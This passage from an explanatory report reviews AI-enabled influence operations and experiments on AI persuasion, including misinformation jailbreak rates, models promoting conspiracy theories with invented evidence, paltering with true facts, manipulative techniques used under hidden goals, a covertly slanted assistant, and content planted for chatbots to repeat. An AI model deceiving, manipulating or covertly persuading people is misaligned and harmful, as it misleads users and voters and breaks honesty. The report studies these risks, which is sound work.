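| 4 | News media outside social networks carry it | Radio in the Central African Republic; the Iranian articles |
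| 5 | A politician, celebrity or other prominent person takes it up | Dark Clark |
| 6 | It leads to a change of policy, violence or other concrete action | None from OpenAI or Anthropic |

The least effective campaigns had almost no audience. In 2025, STORM-2035 posted tweets praising Iran's military strength from accounts that posed as Latin Americans. OpenAI (2025) found that a typical tweet had between 150 and 350 views and no likes, shares or comments. The operator in Kenya had Claude write tweets in batches of exactly 50, many of them praising the energy minister. Anthropic concluded that these tweets failed to reach or influence any real people.

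None of the five operations that OpenAI exposed in May 2024 rose above level 2. Dark Clark was rated 5, but this is weak evidence that AI has since made campaigns far more effective, because most of the operation's methods would have worked without AI. OpenAI observed that both October operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age".

A rating also depends on the furthest point any of the material reached. A single remark by a politician was enough to put Dark Clark at level 5, even if few people heard it. A video with a million views could rate lower if it stayed on one platform. The scale does not measure whether anyone changed their mind.

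The ratings also don't seem entirely consistent. OpenAI gave level 2 to an Iranian operation in January 2025, which ran on several platforms with no sign that real people had picked it up. Anthropic gave level 3 to the operation in Bangladesh, where it saw videos on several platforms but found no evidence of a wider audience. The Bangladesh operation seems to fit level 2 by OpenAI's standard.

### Which operations come to light

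These cases are not a fair sample of what operators do with AI. Each developer sees only how its own models are used, so when an operator uses models from several developers, each sees only part of the operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) linked an actor that OpenAI had banned the year before to an operation that Anthropic had exposed. In 2026, OpenAI found signs that Dark Clark was connected to Politology, a successor to the influence operations of the late Russian oligarch Yevgeny Prigozhin, and Anthropic linked the operator in Bangui to Politology as well. If both companies are right, each saw one branch of the same organisation.

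Refusals can also lead operators to switch to tools that the model's provider can't monitor. Digital Watch describes accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement that used ChatGPT to plan campaigns against dissidents. ChatGPT refused some requests, but related work continued with other tools.

Careless operators are also the most likely to get caught. Dark Clark's operators typed detailed accounts of their work into a system that their opponents could read. A more careful group would write its own memos or use an open-weight model. Detection also depends partly on luck. Anthropic found the operation in Bangui through a tip from outside investigators and the Kenyan one through a tip from OpenAI. Other uses of AI are discovered without any developer's help. Model Republic's *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* began with an odd email to an advocacy group from a reporter nobody could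 trace. The article also alleges that a political group tied to OpenAI funds the site, but this remains unproven.

Companies then choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says it picked the most notable and novel ones, which would make AI misuse look more sophisticated than it usually is. Failing to detect the most careful operators would make it look less sophisticated. In 2024, Goldstein warned against reading too much into a single OpenAI report, according to GZERO Media's *Generative influence*, and the warning still applies. The reports are good evidence that a particular use has occurred but poor evidence of how common it is.

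### The Talarico video and chatbot answers

On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, an account on X posted a video that falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate, of misconduct. The video was probably AI-generated. It drew more than 850,000 views in its first day, before X suspended the account. The research company Graphika and other investigators linked the video to Storm-1516, a Russia-linked group known for fake whistleblower videos.

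By the next morning, Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot were repeating the accusation, as Brandt recounts in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods, found this by asking the tools whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. AI Overview cited sources that did not mention the accusation.

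Brandt attributes the failure to a data void, a subject on which reliable information does not yet exist. Journalists need time to investigate a new accusation, and until they publish, a search may find little except the accusation. The claim was less than a day old, so the chatbots almost certainly found it by searching the web. False material can also enter the text that developers use to train later models, but that takes much longer and its effects are harder to trace.

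A post aimed at people has to win attention in a crowded feed, and readers can see which account it came from. Material planted for chatbots needs no human readers at first, only a place where search software will find it and a question that few reliable pages answer. The chatbot then repeats the claim in a neutral tone to someone who has asked for information, often without the clues that would make a reader suspicious. Suspending the original account may not help if copies remain elsewhere, but planted claims become less useful once reliable reporting answers the question.

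Anthropic found that LKM had designed its articles to raise its sites' search rankings, so their audience might include software as well as people. Nobody has shown that chatbots repeated LKM's stories, but the usual measure of reach, a count of human visitors, would not reveal it if they had.

Writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, Brandt argues that chatbots could bring Russian material to a much broader audience than social media posts can. The Talarico case does not establish this, because NewsGuard showed how the chatbots answered but not how many voters asked. People would usually have to hear about the accusation before asking about it, so the chatbots may have confirmed the story more often than they introduced it. Brandt also doubts that Storm-1516 set out to target chatbots and thinks it may simply have benefited from them.

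### AI swarms

Some researchers expect AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) to take over much of the work that people still do in these campaigns. Writing in *Science* in 2026, Schroeder and colleagues forecast "malicious AI swarms", in which many agents would run false personas with lasting identities and memories. The agents would work towards a common goal, vary what each persona said, and adjust to people's reactions. The researchers fear that swarms could infiltrate online communities and make a fringe opinion look popular.

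Investigators have already seen campaigns automate parts of their work. The MEK network's operators shared an AI agent platform whose memory files held approved sources, banned words and rules for managing accounts, so the agent could keep producing content without a person directing each session. In Bangladesh, one person used a program that had Claude write fake news in batches of 15 headlines and three full stories, then queued the resulting videos for publication. LKM's sites once published nearly identical articles about the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other.

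None of these campaigns was a swarm in the full sense. The MEK network had human managers, and the Bangladeshi program followed a fixed routine and showed no sign of learning from its audience. LKM's articles appeared almost simultaneously, a sign of crude coordination that helped investigators connect the sites. A swarm would have to be better at avoiding such traces.

Tests offer only limited evidence about AI-run campaigns. In *Beyond Spam Bots*, published by the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia (2026) tried to make eight language models break their rules. Prompts seeking misinformation succeeded 5.75% of the time with Claude-4-Sonnet, 17% with GPT-5, 74.25% with DeepSeek-R1 and 80% with an open-weight model whose safety training had been deliberately removed. These results show that an operator can easily find a model that will write misinformation.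 The study didn't test whether AI agents can coordinate, keep their accounts or win anyone's trust.

Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia also describe a seven-day campaign in which five AI personas spread fears about heart medication, starting in an online forum for people with health anxiety. They report that the campaign reached more than 85,000 people, that 347 real users repeated the claims, and that searches for "natural heart supplements" rose 35%. But they do not explain in their walkthrough how they distinguished real users from personas or connected the searches to the campaign, so the account is safer to treat as an illustration of how a swarm might work than as an experiment. Even if the figures are accurate, only about 0.4% of the people reached repeated the claims.

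It is still conjecture that swarms could run for months inside real communities, escape detection and change what large numbers of people believe. A swarm might solve the problem of distributing content as well as writing it, because its personas could join existing groups and earn trust through ordinary conversation, whereas STORM-2035 only posted and waited. The MEK network's use of a real activist's contacts shows why that could work. But each persona would still need an account that survives and people willing to listen to it, and generating text easily provides neither. Platforms could also look for accounts that act together, even if their wording varies. No published case yet shows an autonomous swarm overcoming these obstacles.

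## How well AI changes minds in conversation

Threat reports can show how far a campaign's material spread, but they rarely show whether anyone believed it. Experiments can measure belief directly because researchers decide who talks to the AI and ask everyone the same questions.

### How a persuasion experiment works

Participants rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after an AI model argues for it. A randomly chosen control group gives the same two ratings, but either chats with an AI about something neutral or has no conversation at all.

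Suppose both groups start at an average of 50, and the persuaded group ends at 61 and the control group at 51. The attitude shift is 10 points, because the researchers subtract the control group's one-point rise. That rise must have come from something other than the persuasion, such as thinking about the same question twice. A 10-point shift could come from everyone moving a little or a few people moving a lot, so it doesn't mean that 10% of people switched sides.

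*Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. In the US experiment, more than 2,000 adults rated their preference between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump, talked to an AI that argued for one of them, then rated their preference again. Preferences moved 2 to 3 points towards the AI's candidate, according to Vargiu and Nai's commentary on the study, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, and that candidate's opponents moved more than supporters did. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that this was "not a huge effect" but was substantially bigger than one would expect from campaign advertisements. Experiments on less familiar policies have found larger shifts, possibly because most Americans already knew a great deal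 about both candidates.

### What makes a model persuasive

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin et al., 2025), the largest of those experiments, tested which features of an AI system matter most for persuasion. It recruited 76,977 British adults to discuss one of 707 political positions with one of 19 models. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, although participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid.

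Conversation with GPT-4o or GPT-4.5, a later OpenAI model, was about 50% more persuasive than a 200-word text from the same model. The GPT-4o text shifted attitudes by 6.1 points, and conversation added another 2.9. For GPT-4.5, the figures were 6.9 and 3.6. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) had found no clear advantage for interaction in two American studies, so the benefit may depend on the model and the format.

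The table shows how much each change that the researchers tested added to the attitude shift.

| Change | Added shift (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computation in training | 1.6 |
| OpenAI's newer post-training of GPT-4o | 3.5 |
| Selecting the most persuasive replies, open-source models | 2.3 |
| Selecting the most persuasive replies, commercial models | 0.6 |
| Asking the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
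| Personalisation | 0.4 |

Post-training is the further training that developers give a model after it has learned to predict text. OpenAI's August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o were about the same size, but the newer one was 3.5 points more persuasive. The researchers estimated that even training a model with a hundred times the computation used for the largest ones then available would have added slightly less than that. They could not see what OpenAI had changed, and nothing suggests that the company was trying to make the model more persuasive.

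The researchers also did their own post-training, using 56,283 conversations to train a second model to predict how far each reply would move a person's opinion. The chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at every turn, and the second model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. With this method, a Llama model with only 8 billion parameters became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Llama is open-weight, and a model of this size can run on a laptop. The hard part of copying the method would be obtaining thousands of conversations with a record of how each one changed someone's opinion. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body whose researchers led this work, doesn't allow its staff to share such transcripts with outsiders, partly because others could use them to train persuasive models.

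Changing the model's instructions achieved about as much and was much easier. The researchers compared a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible with seven specific strategies. The best strategy told the model to provide facts and evidence, which raised the average shift from 8.3 to 10.6 points. Two methods from psychology and political campaigning did worse than the basic instruction: moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which draws on personal experience and sympathetic listening.

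Accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. Across all the conversations, 81% of the models' claims were accurate, according to an automated fact-checker whose ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 78% of claims were accurate under most instructions, but only 62% were when the researchers asked it for facts and evidence. When they combined the most persuasive settings, the estimated shift in opinion reached 15.9 points, or 26.1 among people who initially disagreed, and 30% of the claims were inaccurate.

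The errors seem to have been a by-product of making more claims rather than the reason people changed their minds. Conversations with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. When they told one model to make up information, it didn't become more persuasive. That was a weak test of lying, though, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

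### AI against debaters and canvassers

A model that can shift opinions by 10 or 15 points is a greater concern if people can't do the same. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) reports four experiments that compared AI with increasingly skilled human persuaders. Altogether, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 text conversations without being told whether their partner was human.

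The human persuaders included 132 ordinary online workers, and 87 others who had done best in a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten policies everyone would argue about and spent an average of eight paid hours researching them. The 19 professional canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations. The best performers in each group except the ordinary workers could win £1,000.

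| Persuaders | Attitude shift (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament's top performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

AI shifted attitudes by about 13 points. Among people who had opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the various human groups. No individual worker or debater had an estimated effect as large as the AI average.

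Forty-three of the debaters came back for eight hours of coaching with a tool that let them practise against the AI, see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's view, and read what the AI would have written in their place. They then made about 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by only one point, which could easily have been chance.

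The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters only when the researchers made it write shorter messages and reply more slowly. The debaters had written 54 words per message and taken about 95 seconds over each, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. Making the AI write about 55 words and wait 92 seconds reduced its effect by 4.2 points.

In a covert campaign, a false persona that answers every message at once with 300 words of argument would soon look suspicious, and participants rated the slower AI as more human. An operator who needs a chatbot to pass for a person may therefore have to give up much of the advantage it gets from fast, long replies. The chatbot would still be as persuasive as a champion debater, at far lower cost, and could hold as many conversations as there are people willing to talk.

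In the last experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Eighteen canvassers from the same firm, which had raised more than £800,000 for the charity between 2016 and 2023, increased the average donation by 6.6 pence over the control group. Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to explain what a donation would achieve, increased it by 21.3 pence. The canvassers may have been at a disadvantage in text, where they couldn't use their voice or presence, and giving away part of an unexpected pound is much easier than setting up a monthly payment. But the experiment shows that AI's advantage extends beyond survey answers.

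### Claims and personal data

The most likely explanation for AI's persuasive advantage is that it gives people more information. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI down, the number of checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Participants' ratings of how much they had learned and how strong the arguments were each dropped by nearly 12 points. Their ratings of how well the AI understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by about half as much. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. In the 2025 experiments, the number of claims explained 44% of the variation, and each additional claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points.

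None of this proves that the claims themselves change minds, because the slower AI also wrote shorter messages and took longer over them, and the experiment can't separate these effects. Each additional claim also probably adds less than the one before. At 0.3 points per claim, making 25 fewer claims should have reduced the AI's persuasive effect by 7.5 points, but it fell by 4.2.

It also isn't clear from the data why more claims would help. Each may add a little, or a longer list may be more likely to include one that appeals to a particular person. People may also take the number of claims as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing any of them. This last possibility would be close to manipulation under El-Sayed and colleagues' definitions, even if every claim were true, because it works through a mental shortcut.

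The importance of information weakens the common fear that a model with access to personal data will find each person's weak spot. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave models the participants' opinions and their reasons for them. In some versions, they also trained the models on details such as age, gender and party. Personalisation added 0.43 points to an average shift of 8.5, and no method of personalisation added more than one point.

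Smaller studies disagree about personalisation. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) reviews earlier research showing that messages suited to the recipient's personality or values can beat generic ones, and that GPT-4 did better than human debaters when it had demographic information about its opponent. Argyle and colleagues found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), personalised appeals raised more money for charity in one study but not in the other. Appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both studies, so an operator with poor data could get better results without personalising.

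Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers test personalisation. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) points out that in three of the election experiments by Lin and colleagues, every participant talked to an AI that knew their political preferences. A later analysis of those conversations suggested that personalisation was the most effective strategy, but a fourth experiment that included a group without personalisation found no benefit from it.

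Czybik and colleagues' test showed that personal data helps in phishing. The two findings are compatible, because an email has to look relevant before anyone will act on it, whereas a participant in an experiment is already paying attention. A chatbot also learns about people as they talk and can answer their objections, so even the conversations without personalisation were partly tailored. A prepared profile seems to add little to that. If so, keeping personal data from campaigns might make it harder for them to find the right people, but would do little to make the conversations less persuasive.

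### Lies and misleading truths

If people are persuaded by the number of claims, they could be misled when the claims are false. Participants in the 2026 experiments were very bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no connection with whether participants felt that the persuader had lied or made things up.

Costello, Pennycook and Rand showed in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024) that a chatbot could argue people out of conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested whether a chatbot could also argue people into them. They asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had an AI argue for or against it. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false.

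The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards. It raised belief in a theory by 13.6 points when arguing for it and lowered belief by 12.1 points when arguing against it, a difference that could be due to chance. The standard version, with its safeguards, had almost the same effect, raising belief by 11.9 points and lowering it by 12.9. It almost never refused to promote a theory.

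Truth did have an advantage in producing large changes of mind. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard the case against their theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. But participants gave the AI that promoted the theory higher marks for the quality of its arguments, and found it more collaborative, perhaps because it was agreeing with something they already half believed. (The paper contradicts itself on whether these better ratings held across all four experiments.)

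Corrections worked well. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points after the researchers revealed the deception and a second AI conversation rebutted the false claims, ending 5.8 points below where it had started. But the conditions were ideal. The correction came within minutes, addressed the exact claims the person had heard, and came with an admission that the first AI had misled them. The targets of a covert campaign would get no such admission and might never see a correction.

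In a third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. This cut the rise in belief from promoting a theory to 4.6 points, while arguing against a theory still lowered belief by 11 points. In about 15% of the conversations where GPT-4o was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't, and often argued against the theory once it began to set out the facts.

Even when the AI did argue for the theory, it kept 64% of its earlier effect, and only about 6% of its claims were false. It apparently found true facts that pointed to a false conclusion and left out the context that would have weakened them, which psychologists call paltering. Paltering is hard to police because a fact-checker who examines each claim separately could find almost nothing wrong.

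The last experiment compared four newer models, all with their normal safeguards, and gave them permission to invent evidence.

| Model told to promote the theory | Attempted to do so | Change in belief (points) | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | +23.2 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | 94% | +20.9 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | +16.1 | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | −14.0 | 3.6% |

GPT-5.2 usually ignored the instruction and argued against the theory, so its conversations reduced belief. Developers can evidently build a model that resists this kind of misuse, but the other three leading models at the time did not resist it. Among those three, Claude made the fewest false claims and persuaded people the most. The three models differed in many other ways, so this is only weak evidence that making more false claims adds little to persuasion.

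The researchers also asked people to write a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation. Hearing the case against it reduced the share who would publish a post in its favour by 23.9 percentage points. Hearing the case for it increased that share by at most 8.8 points for any model, an increase that was not quite statistically significant. People who had become more convinced may have worried about looking foolish. If real users behave the same way, a campaign could persuade many people in private without getting them to spread its message. For ethical reasons, though, nobody in the study published anything.

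### Manipulative techniques and their effects

Most of these experiments measured persuasion as a whole. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate manipulation. The researchers, who worked mainly at Google DeepMind, ran nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. The company also uses the studies' methods in safety reports on new models.

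The studies covered public policy, finance and health. Participants discussed a policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two food supplements. A control group read one-sided information cards instead of talking to the AI. Afterwards, the researchers tested whether people would act on their views, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus. The researchers had invented the funds, the supplements and the organisations behind the petitions.

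The AI always had a hidden goal, such as winning support for the policy. The researchers either told it to pursue this goal with specific manipulative techniques, or gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone. They separately measured how often the model used manipulative techniques and whether people changed their beliefs or behaviour. For the first measure, another AI model searched the policy conversations for eight techniques from El-Sayed and colleagues' classification, including appeals to guilt and fear, false promises and false urgency.

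The model used at least one manipulative technique in 30.3% of its replies when instructed to manipulate and in 8.8% when it wasn't, so a goal alone can lead a model to manipulate people. But the extra manipulation made little difference. In the policy studies, both versions of the AI changed more beliefs than the cards did, and neither was clearly better. The manipulative version did better on a few measures elsewhere, such as strengthening people's existing views about how to invest.

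Some techniques may even have backfired. People were less likely to be persuaded in conversations where the AI appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to be persuaded where it vilified another group or made them doubt their surroundings. These are only correlations, which the researchers revised after finding an error in how they had filtered the data. The model may also have appealed to fear or guilt because people were already resisting.

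Tests without human participants can give a very different impression. For *CogManip* (2026), Yue, Yan and colleagues had GPT-4o play the user in conversations with 13 models, while another copy of GPT-4o scored the manipulation and the user's resistance to it. The two scores had a correlation of −0.89, so more manipulation went with much less resistance. Perhaps simulated users give in to tactics that annoy real people, or the scoring model tends to give lower resistance scores when it detects manipulation. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on the UK AI Security Institute's research, Gausen (2025) argues that automated tests can find persuasive arguments but can't show how a particular person will respond to them. The contrast between *CogManip* and the study with human participants supports that view.

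Results for one subject or country were also poor predictors of results for others. Gemini was most effective in finance and least effective in health, where participants found it repetitive. Participants in India differed significantly from those in Britain or America in 22 of 24 comparisons. The other large experiments took place mostly in Western countries, so their figures may not apply to many of the people whom influence operations target.

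### How long the effects last

Most of the change fades within a month. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. Vargiu and Nai report that about a third of the shift in candidate preference remained after the same period.

The longest follow-up was in September 2026, when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted everyone from their four experiments. They received new ratings from 2,782 of the people who had discussed policies five to ten months earlier. In this group, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

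Conspiracy theories may be an exception. In the 2024 study by Costello and colleagues, conversations with an AI reduced belief in them for at least two months. Rebutting one theory in detail might have a longer-lasting effect than making a general case for a policy, because people keep hearing arguments about the policy from every side. Nobody has shown that a conspiracy belief lasts as long when an AI has instilled it, because researchers who instil such beliefs in experiments correct them straight away.

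An average effect of 1.9 points from one short conversation is still remarkable after so many months, and it could matter in a close vote if an operator reached enough people. But a campaign would have to hold its conversations shortly before the vote, or keep repeating them, to get effects close to those in the headlines. Researchers don't know whether repeated conversations add to the effect or become less persuasive.

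### What paid experiments leave out

Everyone in these studies had agreed to take part and was paid. The typical policy conversation in the 2026 experiments lasted 14 minutes, and few people would spend that long on a stranger's political arguments without being paid. Field experiments, which test messages on people who haven't signed up to listen, are a better guide to how much attention a campaign would get. Participants in the election experiments also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) notes, which could have made them more wary or more willing to listen.

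Ethics rules, by contrast, probably lead studies to understate the effect of manipulation. Researchers can't threaten people, exploit someone's grief, or leave a participant believing a dangerous lie. Akbulut and colleagues put only small bonuses at risk and did not test highly personalised attempts to exploit vulnerable people. The finding that manipulative techniques added little therefore applies to mild versions of them, used on volunteers with little to lose. A fraudster who spends weeks pretending to be in love with a lonely person may get very different results.

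Trust that builds over time is hard to study in a single session. Gausen describes research by the UK AI Security Institute on relationship-seeking, which is behaviour that encourages a user to form a bond with the AI. Over repeated conversations, people wanted to talk to the AI more but enjoyed it less. Models that showed a moderate amount of relationship-seeking created stronger attachment than models that showed a lot or a little. Participants in the experiments on politics and conspiracy theories had no existing relationship with the AI, so those experiments can't show how much more a chatbot would change someone's mind if that person had come to regard it as a friend.

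## Getting people to listen, and effects outside the laboratory

Outside paid experiments, a campaign has to compete for people's attention. In 1992 the political scientist John Zaller divided persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting or rejecting it. Researchers who pay people to listen ensure that they receive the message, then measure whether they accept it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) estimates what both steps together would cost a political campaign.

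### The cost of a persuaded voter

Their calculation divides the cost of one exposure by its effect:

cost per persuaded voter = cost per exposure / effect per exposure

An exposure is one person seeing an advertisement or having one conversation with a chatbot. The effect is the net share of people exposed who come to support a policy as a result. If an advertisement costs 5 cents per viewer and wins over one viewer in 2,000, each persuaded voter costs $0.05/0.0005, or $100.

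The researchers measured the effects in their own experiments. In the first, 5,198 people watched a three-minute video of a teacher, chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or watched an unrelated video. The teacher and the chatbot both argued that immigrants living in the United States illegally should qualify for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. Each raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately, and about 5 points of that remained five weeks later. The chatbot was equally persuasive whether it admitted to being an AI or claimed to be human. In the second experiment, with 5,267 people and three policies, a newer Claude model was no more persuasive than 30- to 60-second campaign advertisements.

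A chatbot built today might do better. The chatbot in the second experiment wrote 281 words in a typical conversation, slightly fewer than the AI that beat champion debaters wrote in a single message. Chen and colleagues had also told their chatbot to listen, show compassion and build rapport. When Hackenburg and colleagues tested a similar approach, it did worse than simply telling the AI to be persuasive.

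To find out what a conversation costs, the researchers recruited people to talk to the chatbot. They spent $199.74 on Meta advertisements and got 55 conversations, or $3.68 each including about 5 cents for computing. Offering people $1 to chat brought the cost down to $2.64. Recruiting through Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money, cost $2.39. With a 5-point effect, the cost per persuaded voter would be $74, $53 and $48 respectively.

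That makes chatbots look cheaper than advertising. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, cites the comparison to support the idea that persuasion is now "dirt cheap", at least in theory. But Chen and colleagues adjusted only the advertising effect for conditions outside the experiment. They had asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of a video's effect in the experiment would survive if it ran as an unskippable YouTube advertisement. The median answer was 14%, with a range of 1% to 60%. The researchers used the lowest answer, which cut the advertising effect from 5 points to 0.05. They left the chatbot's effect at 5 points, and they acknowledge that this may overstate it.

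In the table, only the first row comes from the paper. The other rows are recalculations from its figures.

| Share of laboratory effect that survives | Advertising, per persuaded voter | Chatbot, per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising 1%, chatbot 100% | $100 | $48 to $74 |
| Advertising 14%, chatbot 100% | $7 | $48 to $74 |
| Both 14% | $7 | $340 to $530 |
| Both 1% | $100 | $4,800 to $7,400 |

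A conversation costs 48 to 74 times as much as one view of an advertisement, so it has to be that many times as effective to break even. In the experiments, the two were about equally effective. The first row favours chatbots because it assumes that a conversation is 100 times as effective outside the laboratory. Even if chatbots kept their full laboratory effect in the outside world, advertising would be cheaper for the same effect as long as it kept more than about 2% of its own.

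Nobody asked the experts about chatbots, so applying their 14% to conversations is a guess. Someone who clicks on an advertisement to debate a chatbot is probably paying more attention than someone waiting for a video to start, so the conversation may keep more of its effect. But when Chen and colleagues compared transcripts, they found that people on Prolific were more persuadable or more willing to engage than people who came through Meta.

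The claim that AI persuasion is cheaper therefore depends on an assumption about how poorly advertising works. The 1% figure has some support, because field experiments on campaign contact often find almost no effect, and experts tend to be overconfident about what persuades people. The price of advertising is also uncertain. Chen and colleagues used the $50 per thousand views that practitioners reported from the 2024 election, while Google's data gave $2.70 to $8.10. At Google's prices, advertising would cost only $5 to $16 per persuaded voter, even with the 1% figure.

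Cheaper AI would barely change these results, because computing accounts for about 5 cents of the cost of each conversation and most of the rest pays for finding someone willing to talk. Willing people are also scarce. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, so reaching all of them would yield 5,500 votes at the full 5-point effect. On Meta, 73 of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement (0.9%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot.

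Chen and colleagues estimate that showing the Meta advertisement to 130 million adults would produce 57,000 votes, compared with 21,000 from a month of YouTube advertising to 42 million people. These figures seem to contradict their conclusion that advertising is easier to scale up, but they depend on the same unequal assumptions about how much of its effect each method keeps. If both kept 14%, the chatbot would win about 8,000 votes and YouTube about 294,000.

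### Eight weeks with a slanted assistant

A company that already runs a popular chatbot doesn't have to recruit an audience. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, which was hard for users to miss. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a subtler approach would work.

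Researchers built an AI assistant with web search, a voice mode and a phone app, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, once participants were used to the assistant, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant had a hidden instruction to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other two groups used the ordinary assistant. At the end, one of these two groups also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

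The researchers chose basic income to give persuasion a good chance of working. Few Americans have firm opinions about it, and it fits easily into conversations about jobs and money. They also paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the open conversation shifted them by 0.36, about ten times as much. A standard deviation is roughly the typical distance between one person's answer and the average. On the five-point scale participants used, the shifts were 0.05 and 0.49 points. Velez and colleagues also treated support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a vote in an imaginary referendum. By that measure, the hidden campaign moved 1% of people to the other side and the open conversation moved 21%.

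The hidden campaign's effect is barely distinguishable from zero. Its 95% interval runs from zero to 0.069, and the effect is statistically significant only on a one-sided test for movement in the intended direction. The interval for the imaginary vote runs from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 3.7 points.

The result was weak partly because basic income seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of the people with the slanted assistant had had a conversation that mentioned it. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, which raised the share to 60% by the end. Even in this group, the assistant mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations.

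But lack of exposure explains only part of the gap. Velez and colleagues estimated an effect of 0.068 on people who received the argument because of the hidden instruction. Reaching everyone would therefore have roughly doubled the overall effect, to about a fifth of the open conversation's. People whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings received more than twice as many arguments as people whose conversations had offered the fewest, but they were no more persuaded.

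In a typical hidden attempt, the sentences that named basic income totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open chat. When the researchers used a similar instruction to promote a positive view of social media and paid people to discuss social media, attitudes moved by 0.168 standard deviations. The hidden instruction evidently worked better when people were discussing the relevant topic.

Timing also favoured the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately, whereas someone in the hidden group might have last read about basic income weeks before the final survey. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for the argument within a day of that survey, the estimated effect of receiving it was 0.14, although these people were not a random sample. If the open conversation's effect faded as quickly as in the earlier GPT-4o experiments, it would be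 about 0.13 to 0.15 after a month, still about four times the effect of the hidden campaign.

People who had the slanted assistant were slightly more likely to think it was biased and trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues argue that a company would therefore lose customers if it offered a slanted assistant. Their evidence is thin, because the differences were only 0.12 to 0.14 points on a five-point scale and participants didn't send significantly fewer messages during the study. They may have kept sending messages because they were earning money by using the assistant.

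A determined company might produce larger effects than the researchers did. The researchers kept the instruction mild, used a second model to remove some of the clumsier arguments, and did not train the assistant to be more persuasive. However, they expect smaller effects in a heated election, where people have stronger opinions.

### AI in the 2026 midterms

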